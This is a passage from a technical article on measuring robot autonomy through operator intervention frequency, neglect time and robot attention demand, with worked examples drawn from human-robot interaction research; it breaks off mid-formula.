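# Operator intervention frequency as a measure of robot and AI agent autonomy

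## What an intervention is and what can be counted about it

Operator intervention frequency is the number of times per hour of operation that a person steps in to direct, correct or help a machine already at work. Engineers also state it per mile or per task. It is one of a family of measures that describe a machine's autonomy by what it needs from people while it runs. Researchers in human-robot interaction, chiefly Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall at Brigham Young University, defined these measures precisely in the early 2000s.

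Two hospital delivery robots can both be sold as autonomous even if one needs much more human help than the other. In the terminology for unmanned vehicles that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued in 2008, a machine operates autonomously if it receives a mission and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". A robot that called for help all day could still meet that definition. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers with "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords, and found that 238 used it only as a label for a robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those the definition was based at least partly on how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Intervention measures quantify autonomy in that sense.

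### Teleoperation, supervisory control and the ten-level scale

In teleoperation, a person away from the machine uses its sensor feedback to drive its motors directly or give it a continuous stream of small goals. In supervisory control, the person gives occasional instructions, and a computer on the machine carries them out for a short period under limited conditions, sensing and adjusting as it goes. The person watches and takes over if necessary. According to a National Academies account of the field, the name comes from an analogy with a human supervisor who directs and watches a subordinate, and it applies whether or not the machine is far away.

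An operator can control an undersea mechanical arm directly or supervise it as it removes a nut from a bolt. A teleoperator guides the hand through every half turn, so the work is one continuous episode that lasts as long as the task. A supervisor places the hand on the nut once and starts a routine in which the arm turns, pulls, checks the resisting force, and repeats until the nut comes free. The supervisor's work comes in separate episodes, which an observer can count.

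Undersea work of this kind was the subject of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the report that introduced the best-known scale of automation. Thomas Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives the motive: people then commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and the scale supplied steps in between. There are ten, which the chapter *Autonomy* in Goodrich and Alan Schultz's survey of human-robot interaction lists in roughly this form:

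1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
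10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The scale remains in use, and the review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023) rates farm robots on a similar ten-point scale. It ranks authority, meaning who picks an action and who can stop it, which a designer settles before the machine does any work. It does not account for time or success. Suppose one hospital robot, at level 5, proposes routes for a nurse to approve, and each route keeps it busy for an hour. Another, at level 7, picks its own routes and reports afterwards, but gets stuck behind a closed door four times an hour. The second robot has the higher level but needs people four times as often.

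A single level also hides differences within one machine. Goodrich and Schultz report an observation by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman that such scales fit each subtask better than a whole job, and that a level for the whole job is an average. A robot that steers entirely by itself but never chooses its destination would get a middle level that describes neither how it steers nor how its destination is chosen. For medical robots, the review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends separate reports of how far the work proceeds without input and of who sets goals, approves risky actions and can override the system. The scale can still describe how a design divides the labour. Sheridan notes in his book the complaint that the scale gave no guidance for designing systems, and replies that the original report was never meant to give any.

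A robot designed for full autonomy may still need frequent human help in use. Crandall and Goodrich (2003), in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, described "so-called fully autonomous" robots that people can program and leave to do a job, but frequently have to reprogram or re-engineer because something fails or needs updating. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, count a system designed for full autonomy as only 80% effective if a person has to intervene 20% of the time, even if it finishes the task. That 20% could mean a fifth of the minutes or a fifth of the attempts, and these figures are very different for a robot that often needs brief help. They add that the calculation can include both the number and the duration of interventions, which is safer than using only one.

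### The cycle of attending to a robot and leaving it alone

An intervention, broadly defined, is one episode in which a person acts to direct, correct or help a machine that is already at work. Switching the machine on does not count, and neither does monitoring, which is watching in readiness to step in without giving any input. Because monitoring is excluded, a count of interventions can understate how much the machine occupies its operator. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the typical product of automation as a job with very high responsibility and very little to do. A person in such a job may intervene once in a shift and still be unable to leave the room.

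The periods between interventions, when the operator is not attending to the robot, are called neglect. In the cycle Crandall and Goodrich describe, the robot's performance rises, usually after a delay, when an operator attends to it. When the operator turns to something else, performance starts to fall as the robot runs out of instructions or meets a situation it cannot handle. The operator has to return before performance drops below an acceptable level. Neglect tolerance is how steeply performance falls during neglect, and interaction time is how long each visit lasts, including the time the operator spends getting oriented and deciding what to do.

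In the simplest case, robot A carries parts across a factory floor. At minute 0 its operator turns to it, looks at the camera picture and gives an instruction, which takes 1 minute in total. Robot A then works alone for 9 minutes, until the operator returns at minute 10. This cycle repeats every 10 minutes, so the operator intervenes 6 times an hour. The interventions take 6 minutes of each hour, and the robot works alone for the other 54.

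The time between these interventions is 10 minutes from the start of one to the start of the next, and 9 minutes from the end of one to the start of the next. The difference is always the interaction time. Only the start-to-start time converts directly into a frequency, which here is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 interventions per hour. Dividing 60 by 9 gives about 6.7, which is the number of interventions per hour of *unattended* work. Using that figure as the frequency causes a small error for robot A, but the error grows with the length of the interventions. A machine that works alone for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of help has one intervention an hour, but dividing 60 by the end-to-start time would give 1.33.

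Crandall and Goodrich define "interaction rate" as the time from the end of one interaction between a person and the robot to the start of the next, so a high "rate" in their sense means that interventions are rare.

It is slightly unclear when a period of neglect ends. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a switching interval, in which an operator who returns to a robot needs a moment to grasp its situation and the robot's performance may keep falling. The paper ends the period of neglect when the operator's attention returns "and performance again climbs", but those are two different moments. If robot A's operator spends the first 20 seconds of each visit just looking, an observer watching the operator's eyes will record 9 minutes of neglect and 1 minute of interaction, while a log of joystick movements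 will show 9 minutes 20 seconds of neglect and 40 seconds of interaction. The start-to-start gap is 10 minutes either way, provided the observer sticks to one convention, which is a good reason to prefer it when the only record is a log.

Analysts who use logs also have to decide what to treat as one episode. If the operator makes six one-minute visits an hour and sends four commands during each, a program that counts commands will report 24 interventions an hour, while a person watching would report 6. An analyst can group commands using a cut-off, for instance by treating those less than 30 seconds apart as one intervention, but then has to state the cut-off along with the result.

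Steinfeld and colleagues also propose timing the response when a robot has trouble. They divide it into the time to deliver the robot's request, the time for the operator to notice it, the time to understand the situation and plan, and the time to act. Only the last two are part of the interaction time. Steinfeld and colleagues allow timing to start either when the robot first requests help or when the operator first recognizes the problem, but the second option leaves out any time when the robot was in difficulty and nobody had noticed.

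### What goes into the count

So far every visit to robot A has counted the same, but people attend to robots for different reasons. Sometimes robot A is wedged against a pallet and someone has to rescue it. The help may be physical, as when a person walks over and pulls it free, or cognitive, as when the operator looks at the picture and finds it a way out. At other times the operator sees it swing close to a shelf and corrects it with the joystick, although it would have cleared the shelf by itself. Such a correction depends as much on how nervous the operator is as on how well the robot steers. A log rarely shows whether a correction was necessary, because the operator stepped in before anyone could see what the robot would have done by itself.

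Operators also act during routine operation. Robot A needs its next destination after it delivers its load, or its software requires the operator to press a button to approve entry into a busy aisle, as in level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Occasionally the operator changes their mind because another workstation needs the parts more urgently.

Definitions of "intervention" differ. NIST reserves the term for an unanticipated action or input that a person must supply to complete the task, and treats planned exchanges as normal interaction. Steinfeld and colleagues count any unplanned interaction, whether or not the task depended on it. In a hypothetical ten-hour shift, an operator visits robot A 60 times, for 6 rescues, 9 needless corrections, 3 changes of mind, 12 approvals and 30 assignments of the next destination. Only the 6 rescues are interventions under NIST's definition, but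 the corrections and changes of mind also count under Steinfeld's, which brings the total to 18.

| Events counted | In ten hours | Per hour | Average time, start to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues only | 6 | 0.6 | 100 minutes |
| Rescues, corrections and changes of mind | 18 | 1.8 | 33 minutes |
| The same, plus approvals | 30 | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Everything, including next destinations | 60 | 6 | 10 minutes |

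The top row follows NIST's wording, and the row below it follows that of Steinfeld and colleagues, if approvals count as planned because the designer built them in. The same robot on the same day scores 0.6 or 6 interventions per hour, depending on what is counted. By counting only rescues, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 100 minutes between interventions, even though operators make an average of nine other visits in that time. A buyer who left the robot alone for 100 minutes would find it standing idle because it had no destination.

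The bottom row is the right measure of how much of the operator's day the robot takes up, since a change of mind interrupts the operator just as a rescue does. Rescues are the better measure of the robot's competence, and approvals should be reported separately because a designer can change their number at will. If the manufacturer removes the approval step, the total drops from 6 an hour to 4.8 without the robot becoming more skilled, and the number of rescues may well rise as bad plans run unchecked.

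Destination assignments can be adjusted in the same way. If the operator can queue five at a time, 30 assignments become 6 and the total falls to 3.6 an hour, though each visit will probably take longer. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) lists the levels at which a person may direct a machine, from a whole mission through goals, tasks and routes down to the control of single motors. One instruction near the top can replace dozens near the bottom. Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of an operator who spends 5 minutes entering a plan that keeps a robot navigating for an hour. Under their definition, this is not an intervention, because it is planned. The 5 minutes are still included in the ratio of operator time to robot time, 1 to 12, which is closely related to the share of clock time that a robot takes from its operator.

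Who starts the episode also matters. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest recording the percentages of requests for assistance made by the robot and by the operator, along with the number of interruptions that the operator rates as non-critical. A robot that cannot detect its own trouble sends no requests, so its interventions depend on somebody watching. Suppose that robot A's operator attends to it at minutes 0, 10, 20 and 30 and then goes to lunch. At minute 35 the robot gets stuck against a pallet and stays there for the rest of the hour. The log shows 4 interventions instead of the usual 6, so frequency alone would make robot A appear more autonomous than usual, even though it was stuck for 25 minutes.

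## Neglect tolerance: how long a robot can be left alone

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It is a single figure derived from the robot's neglect tolerance. Robot A spent half an hour alone because its operator was at lunch, so that half hour doesn't measure the robot's abilities.

### Neglect as a communication delay

The idea came from work on having one person run several robots. In the workshop paper *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) at Brigham Young University described a laptop interface for directing two small wheeled robots. When the operator turns from one robot to the other, the first receives no new input until the operator comes back. They compared this voluntary delay to a communication delay, which they put at around 45 minutes between Earth and Mars, 5 seconds between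 Earth and the Moon, and half a second between their own laptop and robot.

Goodrich and colleagues proposed controlling neglected robots with methods that engineers had already developed for controlling robots across delays. They matched methods for short delays to robots that the operator rarely leaves, and those for long delays to robots left often. Neglect is much like a delay for the robot, which has to act on old instructions in either case. The resemblance is weaker for the operator, because someone commanding a Mars rover knows how long the delay is and can plan each batch of commands to fill it, while a person with several robots often cannot tell when they will get back to a particular one.

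Their system had several modes that the operator could switch between. In the mode closest to manual control, the operator steered with a joystick and the robot moderated any command that looked risky. In another, the robot followed waypoints that the operator had placed on a map. In the most autonomous mode, the robot wandered and mapped its surroundings without human input.

Goodrich and colleagues drew a "neglect curve" for each mode, with the robot's effectiveness on the vertical axis and the amount of neglect on the horizontal. The joystick curve starts highest and drops almost vertically, because the robot fails as soon as the operator looks away. The curve for full autonomy is flat but low, because wandering and mapping are of limited use. The waypoint curve lies between them and drops off when the waypoints run out. In their view, a good design moves the "knee" of the curve as far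 to the right as possible. They based all the curves on what they expected and had not yet measured any. For their first experiment, they planned to have a person drive a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3653 by sevens.

### The neglect curve and its threshold

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses neglect time as its basic measure of a robot's autonomy. It explains the measure with an artificial world in which a robot starts in one corner and a target sits in the opposite corner, with trees and rocks in between. The user gives the robot a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. The user can also set a distance so the robot stops at a planned turning point. The robot's effectiveness at any moment is how fast it is progressing towards the target.

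On a single leg of the journey, this robot's neglect curve is a cliff. It works at full effectiveness until it stops, and after that it achieves nothing. Ideally it stops at the turning point, but it may drift into a tree first, or its odometer may misjudge the distance. The gradual slope appears only in the average over many legs. Suppose that in five runs the robot stops after 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds:

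| Time since the user last attended | Runs still moving | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 seconds | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 20 to 30 seconds | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 30 to 40 seconds | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 40 to 50 seconds | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 50 to 60 seconds | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| After 60 seconds | 0 of 5 | 0% |

To get a neglect time from this curve, the user must choose a threshold, the lowest effectiveness they will accept. With a threshold of 50%, the neglect time is 40 seconds, because the average drops from 60% to 40% at that point. The neglect time is 30 seconds with a threshold of 70% and 20 seconds with a threshold of 90%.

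A user who returns just after 40 seconds has a 40% chance of finding the robot moving at full speed and a 60% chance of finding it standing still, rather than finding it working at 40% effectiveness. For a robot that either works or stops, the threshold represents how much risk of finding it stopped the user will accept.

Olsen and Goodrich also describe neglect time as the average time the robot keeps working. In the example this average is also 40 seconds, because the stopping times are symmetrical. If the robot instead stopped after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 seconds, the average would be 60 seconds, but the curve would fall below 50% after 30 seconds. A user who relied on the average and came back after a minute would find the robot stopped four times out of five.

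A neglect curve describes a robot in a particular world. Olsen and Goodrich point out that their world could grow to contain thousands of trees and rocks without changing the curve, as long as the number per unit of area stayed the same. A higher density changes the curve because the robot meets an obstacle sooner. If the trees are placed at random, doubling their density halves the average distance to the first one, and therefore the average time until the robot stops. Faulty sensors, other vehicles and rough ground can also make a task more complex, so a neglect time measured in an empty warehouse is of little use for planning how to run the robot in a hospital.

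Papers use the term "neglect tolerance" differently. Olsen and Goodrich use it for both the curve and the time derived from it. Crandall and colleagues (2005) call the curve "neglect impact" and define neglect tolerance as a pair of numbers, the neglect time and the interaction time.

### Measuring the curve with secondary tasks

To measure a neglect curve, an experimenter has to get people to leave a robot alone, which they have little reason to do if operating it is their only task. The Brigham Young group therefore gave participants a second task. Crandall and Goodrich (2002), in *Characterizing efficiency of human robot interaction*, used arithmetic as the second task when comparing two kinds of joystick driving: direct control, in which the robot only obeyed the joystick, and shared control, in which it also used its sonar to steer around obstacles.

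Crandall's master's thesis, *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (2003), describes the experiment. Four people who had never driven the robot took it around the top floor of the computer science department. They held the joystick in the right hand and used a mouse in the left to answer two-digit arithmetic problems. They could call up a problem whenever they liked, but then had five seconds to answer it. Crandall counted the time when an unanswered problem was on the screen as neglect. He scored the driving by dividing the fastest possible time for the course, 170 seconds, by the time the person took.

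| Average of four drivers | Direct control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on arithmetic | 38% | 57% |
| Driving performance | 63% | 85% |
| Problems attempted per minute | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Problems answered correctly | 74% | 83% |

All four drivers drove faster and spent more time on arithmetic under shared control. When Crandall repeated the experiment in a simulator with seven people, the difference was smaller. They spent 72% of their time on arithmetic under shared control and 64% under direct control, and two of the seven drove slightly slower with the robot's help. These results suggest that obstacle avoidance lets people look away more, but they do not give a neglect time, because a driver could have reached 57% through many glances at the arithmetic, each no longer than five seconds, with one hand still on the joystick.

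For the neglect curve itself, the experimenter has to decide how long the robot goes unattended. Crandall and Goodrich did so in their 2003 study, in which 40 people guided simulated robots through mazes. They compared three combinations of interface and robot behaviour:

- With *Teleop*, the person steered with a joystick.
- With *P2P*, short for point-to-point, the person clicked a button to tell the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn right.
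- With *Scripted*, the person placed a series of markers on a map and the robot visited them in order.

All three used the same obstacle avoidance. Each person took part in three ten-minute sessions, for a total of 120 (15 with Teleop, 48 with P2P and 57 with Scripted). In each session, the person guided two robots to a succession of goals. They could attend to a robot for as long as they wanted before pressing a button to leave it, and the computer then decided when they could return. The absences ranged from 5 to 30 seconds for P2P and from 10 to 60 seconds for Scripted. In the meantime, the person attended to the other robot or did arithmetic. A Teleop robot becomes useless as soon as its driver leaves, so people had little incentive to leave one, and the computer ended those visits after about ten seconds.

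Crandall and Goodrich measured performance from moment to moment by dividing the robot's speed toward its goal along the shortest route by its top speed, 30 inches per second. A robot heading straight for its goal at top speed scores 1, one standing still scores 0, and one moving away has a negative score. They also gave each stretch of maze a complexity between 0 and 1, which rose with the number of intersections and the amount of clutter.

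In mazes with a complexity of 0.35, a Scripted robot was still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds alone. P2P robots had fallen almost to zero by then, and Teleop robots had dropped to zero immediately. P2P robots did much worse in more complex mazes. According to Crandall's thesis, their performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds at a complexity of 0.2, but at a complexity of 0.6 it started at about 0.42 and was close to zero within about 12 seconds. P2P robots often got turned around while avoiding clutter and could not detect that they were going the wrong way. Scripted robots declined much more slowly, and their average performance was still above zero after a minute at every complexity Crandall plotted.

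In one of the Scripted results, performance unexpectedly kept rising for a few seconds after the person had left, because the robot first had to turn towards its next marker. Crandall concluded that people generally trusted these robots, since they had moved on without waiting to see whether the robot set off correctly.

The same sessions gave a measure of interface efficiency, which is how quickly performance rises once a person starts attending to the robot. Teleop was the best of the three, with robots reaching peak performance in a few seconds. P2P and Scripted took about ten seconds longer. With P2P in mazes of medium complexity, whether the robot had been alone for 10 seconds or 30 made little difference after the first four or five seconds of attention. Crandall took this as a sign that people relied on the display to catch up and did not try to remember what the robot had been doing.

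Visits to Scripted robots took about as long after 40 seconds of neglect as after 20, but took longer after 60. Crandall attributes this to the many visits at 20 and 40 seconds in which the person only checked that the robot was following its markers and then moved on. After a minute, the robot had often reached its goal and needed a new set of markers. A log that counted every visit as an intervention would therefore include many in which the robot needed no help.

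The simulated robots had perfect sensors and moved exactly as commanded, so Crandall cautioned against applying the measured curves to real robots, although he expected them to show the same general trends.

### When the user steps in first

Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. In the first, the experimenter puts the robot at a random place, gives it a random goal, and times how long it makes progress before its effectiveness drops below the threshold. Nobody intervenes, so the result depends only on the robot and the difficulty of the task.

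In their experiments, however, users often stepped in before the robot reached that point. A robot driving into a dead end may get closer to its target the whole way in, so it appears effective until it meets the wall. A user who can see the whole area can tell much earlier that the robot will have to come back out. Under the first measurement, the robot still gets credit for the time it spends driving in.

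The second measurement runs from the user's instruction until the robot's effectiveness drops below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction, whichever happens first. Olsen and Goodrich consider this more accurate, but it makes the result depend on the user, especially on how much the user trusts the robot. If a robot can work for 10 minutes before it fails, a user who waits for it to fail records 10 minutes, while a nervous user who gives it a new instruction every 3 minutes records 3. Too much trust cannot lengthen the result, because the measurement still ends when the robot fails. For the same runs and threshold, the second measurement is therefore never longer than the first.

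Distrust also affects the goals users set. Olsen and Goodrich say that people who do not understand a robot's abilities give it more conservative goals, so it runs out of work sooner and neglect time falls further. In the maze study, the computer controlled the absences, so nobody could return early, but distrust showed in longer visits. P2P robots often failed to carry out their commands in complex mazes, so people watched them for longer before leaving.

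In a simulator, an experimenter can make the user leave the robot alone, because a stuck robot does no damage there. The user of a real robot near people or traffic must be free to step in at any time, so some periods of neglect will end before the robot has failed, and this affects the calculation of neglect tolerance. In an invented example, a robot works alone for periods of 4, 6 and 8 minutes. The first two end when the robot fails, but the user ends the third while the robot is still working well.

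The average of the three periods is 6 minutes, but this treats the third as though the robot had failed after 8 minutes. Statisticians call the third observation censored, because it shows only that the robot would have lasted *at least* 8 minutes. Leaving out this period, the robot's longest, makes the error worse because it lowers the average to 5 minutes.

A better estimate is possible if the robot has a constant failure rate, meaning that it is as likely to fail in its tenth minute alone as in its first. The total time alone is 18 minutes, and there were two failures in that time, so the estimated average time to failure is 18 ÷ 2 = 9 minutes. The formula follows from the probabilities. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of lasting *t* minutes is e^(−λt), and the probability density for a failure at exactly *t* minutes is λe^(−λt). The likelihood of all three observations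 is therefore

λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−6λ) × e^(−8λ) = λ²e^(−18λ),

which is greatest when λ = 2/18, or one failure every 9 minutes.

A constant failure rate is plausible for a robot that could meet a randomly placed tree at any moment, but it is wrong for one following a list of waypoints, because the robot is certain to stop when the list runs out. If the waypoints in the third period would have lasted only 10 minutes, the average of the three periods could have been at most (4 + 6 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 6.7 minutes.

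The estimate of 9 minutes also assumes that the user returned for a reason unrelated to the robot's condition, such as nervousness. If the user came back because the robot was about to enter a dead end, the third period was in effect a failure too, and 6 minutes is a better estimate. Estimating neglect time from a log therefore requires knowing why each period ended, as well as when. It also requires far more than two failures, because the usual 95% confidence interval around the 9 minutes runs from about 2.5 to 74 minutes. If a cautious user ends every period early, there are no failures to divide by, and the log gives only a lower limit on neglect time.

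### Slow robots and movable thresholds

Olsen and Goodrich object to using neglect time alone because a designer can increase it just by slowing the robot down. If a robot needs help at each tree and the next tree is 60 metres away, its neglect time is 60 seconds at 1 metre per second, 120 seconds at half that speed, and more than 16 hours at 1 millimetre per second. Slowing down doesn't make the robot any better at avoiding trees. It still needs help every 60 metres, and even at half speed it spends at least twice as long in motion on the same journey.

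Neglect time is misleading when the job is to reach the target quickly, because it measures how long the robot keeps working but not how much it gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing down might be very effective if the job were instead to study the trees and rocks along the way.

A threshold can correct for this if it is the same absolute speed for every robot. If the user needs progress of at least 0.6 metres per second, the slower robot falls short from the start and has a neglect time of zero. But if the threshold is 50% of each robot's own top speed, the slower robot passes and keeps its neglect time of 120 seconds. Crandall and Goodrich's performance score has the same weakness, because the capacity in its denominator can be the robot's own or that of something else. This made no difference in their mazes, where every robot had the same top speed, but a comparison between robots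 of different speeds would have to use one capacity for all of them.

Even at a single speed, the threshold strongly affects the result. Crandall and Goodrich used 50% of peak performance, and Crandall's thesis adds 70%. The table below applies both thresholds to the P2P results, along with a fixed threshold of 0.3. The times are approximate because they are interpolated linearly between the values Crandall reports, with the starting value taken as the peak.

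| Complexity | Performance at the start | Neglect time at 50% of peak | Neglect time at 70% of peak | Neglect time at a fixed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 20 seconds | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |

With either percentage threshold, a person can leave the robot alone about three times as long in the simpler maze as in the more complex one. With the fixed threshold, it is about six times as long, because the fixed threshold doesn't drop in the maze where the robot's peak performance is lower, as a percentage of the peak does. People would also have to return a little before these times were up, because the switching interval lasted a couple of seconds. Crandall found that this left no acceptable period of neglect for P2P in some of the more complex mazes.

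Small studies make the figures even less certain. Crandall approximated the curves using only three people for each type of control, and the results were usually within 0.2 of those from the full study. This was accurate enough to show that Scripted robots tolerated more neglect than P2P robots. But the P2P curve in the simpler maze falls by only 0.015 per second, so an error of 0.2 in its height would shift the 20-second neglect time by about 13 seconds at a fixed threshold.

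Crandall's thesis also offers a less arbitrary way to choose a threshold. He calculated the robot's average performance under many thresholds and plotted it against robot attention demand, the share of clock time the operator spends on the robot. For P2P at a complexity of 0.2, average performance was highest when the operator spent about half the time on the robot, and only slightly lower at 30%. An operator with other work might accept the lower performance, while someone with a single robot would have no reason to. The right threshold, and therefore the neglect time, depends partly on what else the operator has to do.

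The choice of threshold matters most for a robot with a flat neglect curve, such as the 2001 robot that wandered around making maps. If its performance stays at 0.3 however long its operator is away, its neglect time is unlimited with a threshold of 0.29 and zero with a threshold of 0.31.

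## The share of clock time spent on the robot

Neglect time leaves out how long each of the operator's visits takes. A robot that works alone for an hour saves little labour if it then needs an hour of help. Robot attention demand takes both into account. It is the share of clock time that one robot takes from its operator:

robot attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

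Olsen and Goodrich proposed this measure, robot attention demand, together with free time, which is 1 minus the demand. Robot A needs 1 minute of attention and then works alone for 9 minutes, so its demand is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Its operator has 90% free time. When a person drives a robot by joystick, or drives an ordinary car, the neglect time is close to zero and the demand is close to 100%.

The share also equals the intervention frequency multiplied by the interaction time. One cycle, from the start of one intervention to the start of the next, lasts for the interaction time plus the neglect time, so the frequency is 1 ÷ (interaction time + neglect time). Multiplying this by the interaction time gives the formula above. Robot A has 6 interventions an hour of 1 minute each, which comes to 6 minutes an hour, or 10%. If the interventions vary in length, the same calculation works with their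 average length.

The formula assumes that the operator returns exactly when the neglect time is up. If robot A's operator comes back after only 4 minutes each time, the robot takes 1 minute in every 5, or 20%. If the operator comes back late, the share depends on how the analyst treats the time when the robot isn't working. In the hour when robot A's operator went to lunch, the operator spent 4 minutes on the robot, which worked alone for 31 minutes and was stuck for the other 25. Dividing 4 by 60 gives a share of about 7%, which makes robot A look less demanding than usual. Olsen and Goodrich include only the robot's effective time in the denominator, so by their definition the demand was 4 ÷ 35, or about 11%.

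### The argument for the share

In *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2002), Yanco and Drury define a robot's autonomy as the percentage of time that it carries out its task on its own, and intervention as the percentage of time that a person must control it. The two add up to 100%. Robonaut, a NASA robot whose operator wears gloves to move its hands, has 0% autonomy. Two tour-guide robots, Polly at an MIT laboratory and Minerva at the Smithsonian, are close to 100%. Yanco and Drury put Wheelesley, a robotic wheelchair, at 75% autonomy and 25% intervention. It kept to the middle of paths and avoided obstacles while its user gave the directions. The wheelchair doesn't fit their definition well, because it could be avoiding an obstacle while its user was giving it a direction, and that time would count toward both percentages. Yanco and Drury kept the definition in *Classifying Human-Robot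 Interaction* (2004), but described it as "very simple" and mentioned neglect as another way to measure autonomy.

Yanco and Drury offer the share as a definition and do not argue that it is better than a count. Steinfeld and colleagues list the number of interventions per unit of time, the average time per intervention and the ratio of operator time to robot time side by side, without choosing between them. Still, the definitions supply most of an argument for the share:

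1. The purpose of making a robot autonomous is to save human attention.
2. An operator has 60 minutes in an hour, and a minute spent on one robot is not available for anything else.
3. A count of interventions treats a visit of 5 seconds and a visit of 20 minutes as equal.
4. The share multiplies the count by the average length of a visit, so it gives the operator's total time.
5. If two robots do the same work equally well, the one with the smaller share therefore saves more attention and is the more autonomous of the two.

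The first premise comes from Olsen and Goodrich, who write that they want "effective servants" and have no interest in robots that do whatever they like. The third and fourth are arithmetic. The second is true, but the conclusion also requires all the remaining minutes to be equally useful, which is less certain.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two robots. Robot B takes 10 minutes of its operator's time at each intervention and then works alone for 20:

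| | Interventions per hour | Interaction time | Time alone | Share of operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 6 | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 10% |
| Robot B | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 33% |

Robot B is more autonomous when measured by intervention frequency, since it needs a third as many interventions as robot A. It also has a longer neglect time, 20 minutes against 9. But robot B's operator spends 20 minutes of every hour on it, while robot A's operator spends only 6. Anyone paying for the operator's time would prefer robot A, provided that the two robots get the same amount of work done.

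Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point with an imagined robot that accepts instructions in predicate logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. The user writes formulas describing the world and the desired behaviour, and the robot reasons from them and works well for a long time. But writing the formulas may take so long that the robot takes more of the user's time than a simpler one would. If robot A had this interface and ran for 45 minutes after every 30 minutes of writing, its operator would intervene less than once an hour, but the robot's share of the operator's time would rise from 10% to 40%.

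Olsen and Goodrich also count re-engineering and reprogramming an autonomous robot as interaction, and they say the robot may run unattended for only a small fraction of the time its operator spends on it. With 10 hours of programming for every hour of running, the demand is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, even if nobody touches the robot during the run. That is close to the figure for a robot driven by joystick.

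This result depends heavily on how long a program remains useful. If the same 10 hours of programming keep the robot running for 100 hours, the demand is 10 ÷ 110, or 9%. It also depends on whose time the analyst includes. If the manufacturer's engineers do the programming, a hospital that counts only its own staff's time will get a much smaller share than the manufacturer would.

### Equal shares with different numbers of interruptions

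Robot C needs 6 seconds of attention every minute. Its share is 10%, the same as robot A's, but its operator intervenes 60 times an hour instead of 6. Both operators have 54 free minutes an hour, but robot A's operator gets them in 9-minute stretches, long enough to answer an email or inspect a machine, while robot C's operator gets only 54 seconds at a time.

Suppose that each operator does absorbing work between visits, and so needs 20 seconds longer at every visit to get oriented. If the robots' neglect times stay the same, the shares become:

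| | Share before | Calculation with 20 more seconds | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10% | 80 ÷ (80 + 540) | 13% |
| Robot B | 33% | 620 ÷ (620 + 1,200) | 34% |
| Robot C | 10% | 26 ÷ (26 + 54) | 33% |

Robot C now takes about as much of its operator's time as robot B. The extra 20 seconds is a fixed cost of each visit, so the total cost in an hour depends on how many visits there are. (Robot C's visits drop from 60 to 45 an hour, because each cycle now lasts 80 seconds.)

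Interaction time includes the time an operator needs to get oriented, and a correct measurement would have given 33% for robot C, so this example does not refute the share as a measure. However, small errors in interaction time matter a great deal when interventions are frequent. An analyst working from a command log would probably record 6 seconds per visit and miss the other 20. That error would be minor for robot A but would hide most of the operator time spent on robot C.

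After each visit, the operator also needs time to get back into their other work, which interaction time does not include. If this takes another 20 seconds, robot A's operator loses 20 seconds of each 9-minute stretch. Robot C's operator loses 20 of each 54 seconds, which leaves 34 useful seconds in an 80-second cycle, or about 43% of the clock, compared with the 67% given by the formula for free time.

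The share alone is therefore not enough to show how much other work an operator can do. Frequency and interaction time together are more informative, because their product is the share and neither can be recovered from the share alone.

### Slow robots and operator minutes per task

Slowing a robot down distorts the share of time spent on it as well as its neglect time. If robot A drives at half speed and its neglect time doubles to 18 minutes, its share falls from 10% (1 ÷ 10) to about 5% (1 ÷ 19), even though it gets less done.

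Dividing the operator's time by the number of tasks completed avoids this problem. Robot A received 30 destinations in its ten-hour shift, so it makes 3 deliveries an hour. In each 20-minute delivery, it works alone for 18 minutes and gets two 1-minute visits from the operator, for a total of 2 operator minutes. At half speed, it works alone for 36 minutes per delivery and gets the same two visits, so each delivery still takes 2 operator minutes, but the robot makes only about 1.6 deliveries an hour.

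Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, use a related measure for fleets of robots that learn from the people who help them. They call it return on human effort, and it is the average value of

(*M* ÷ *N*) × *R* ÷ (1 + *H*),

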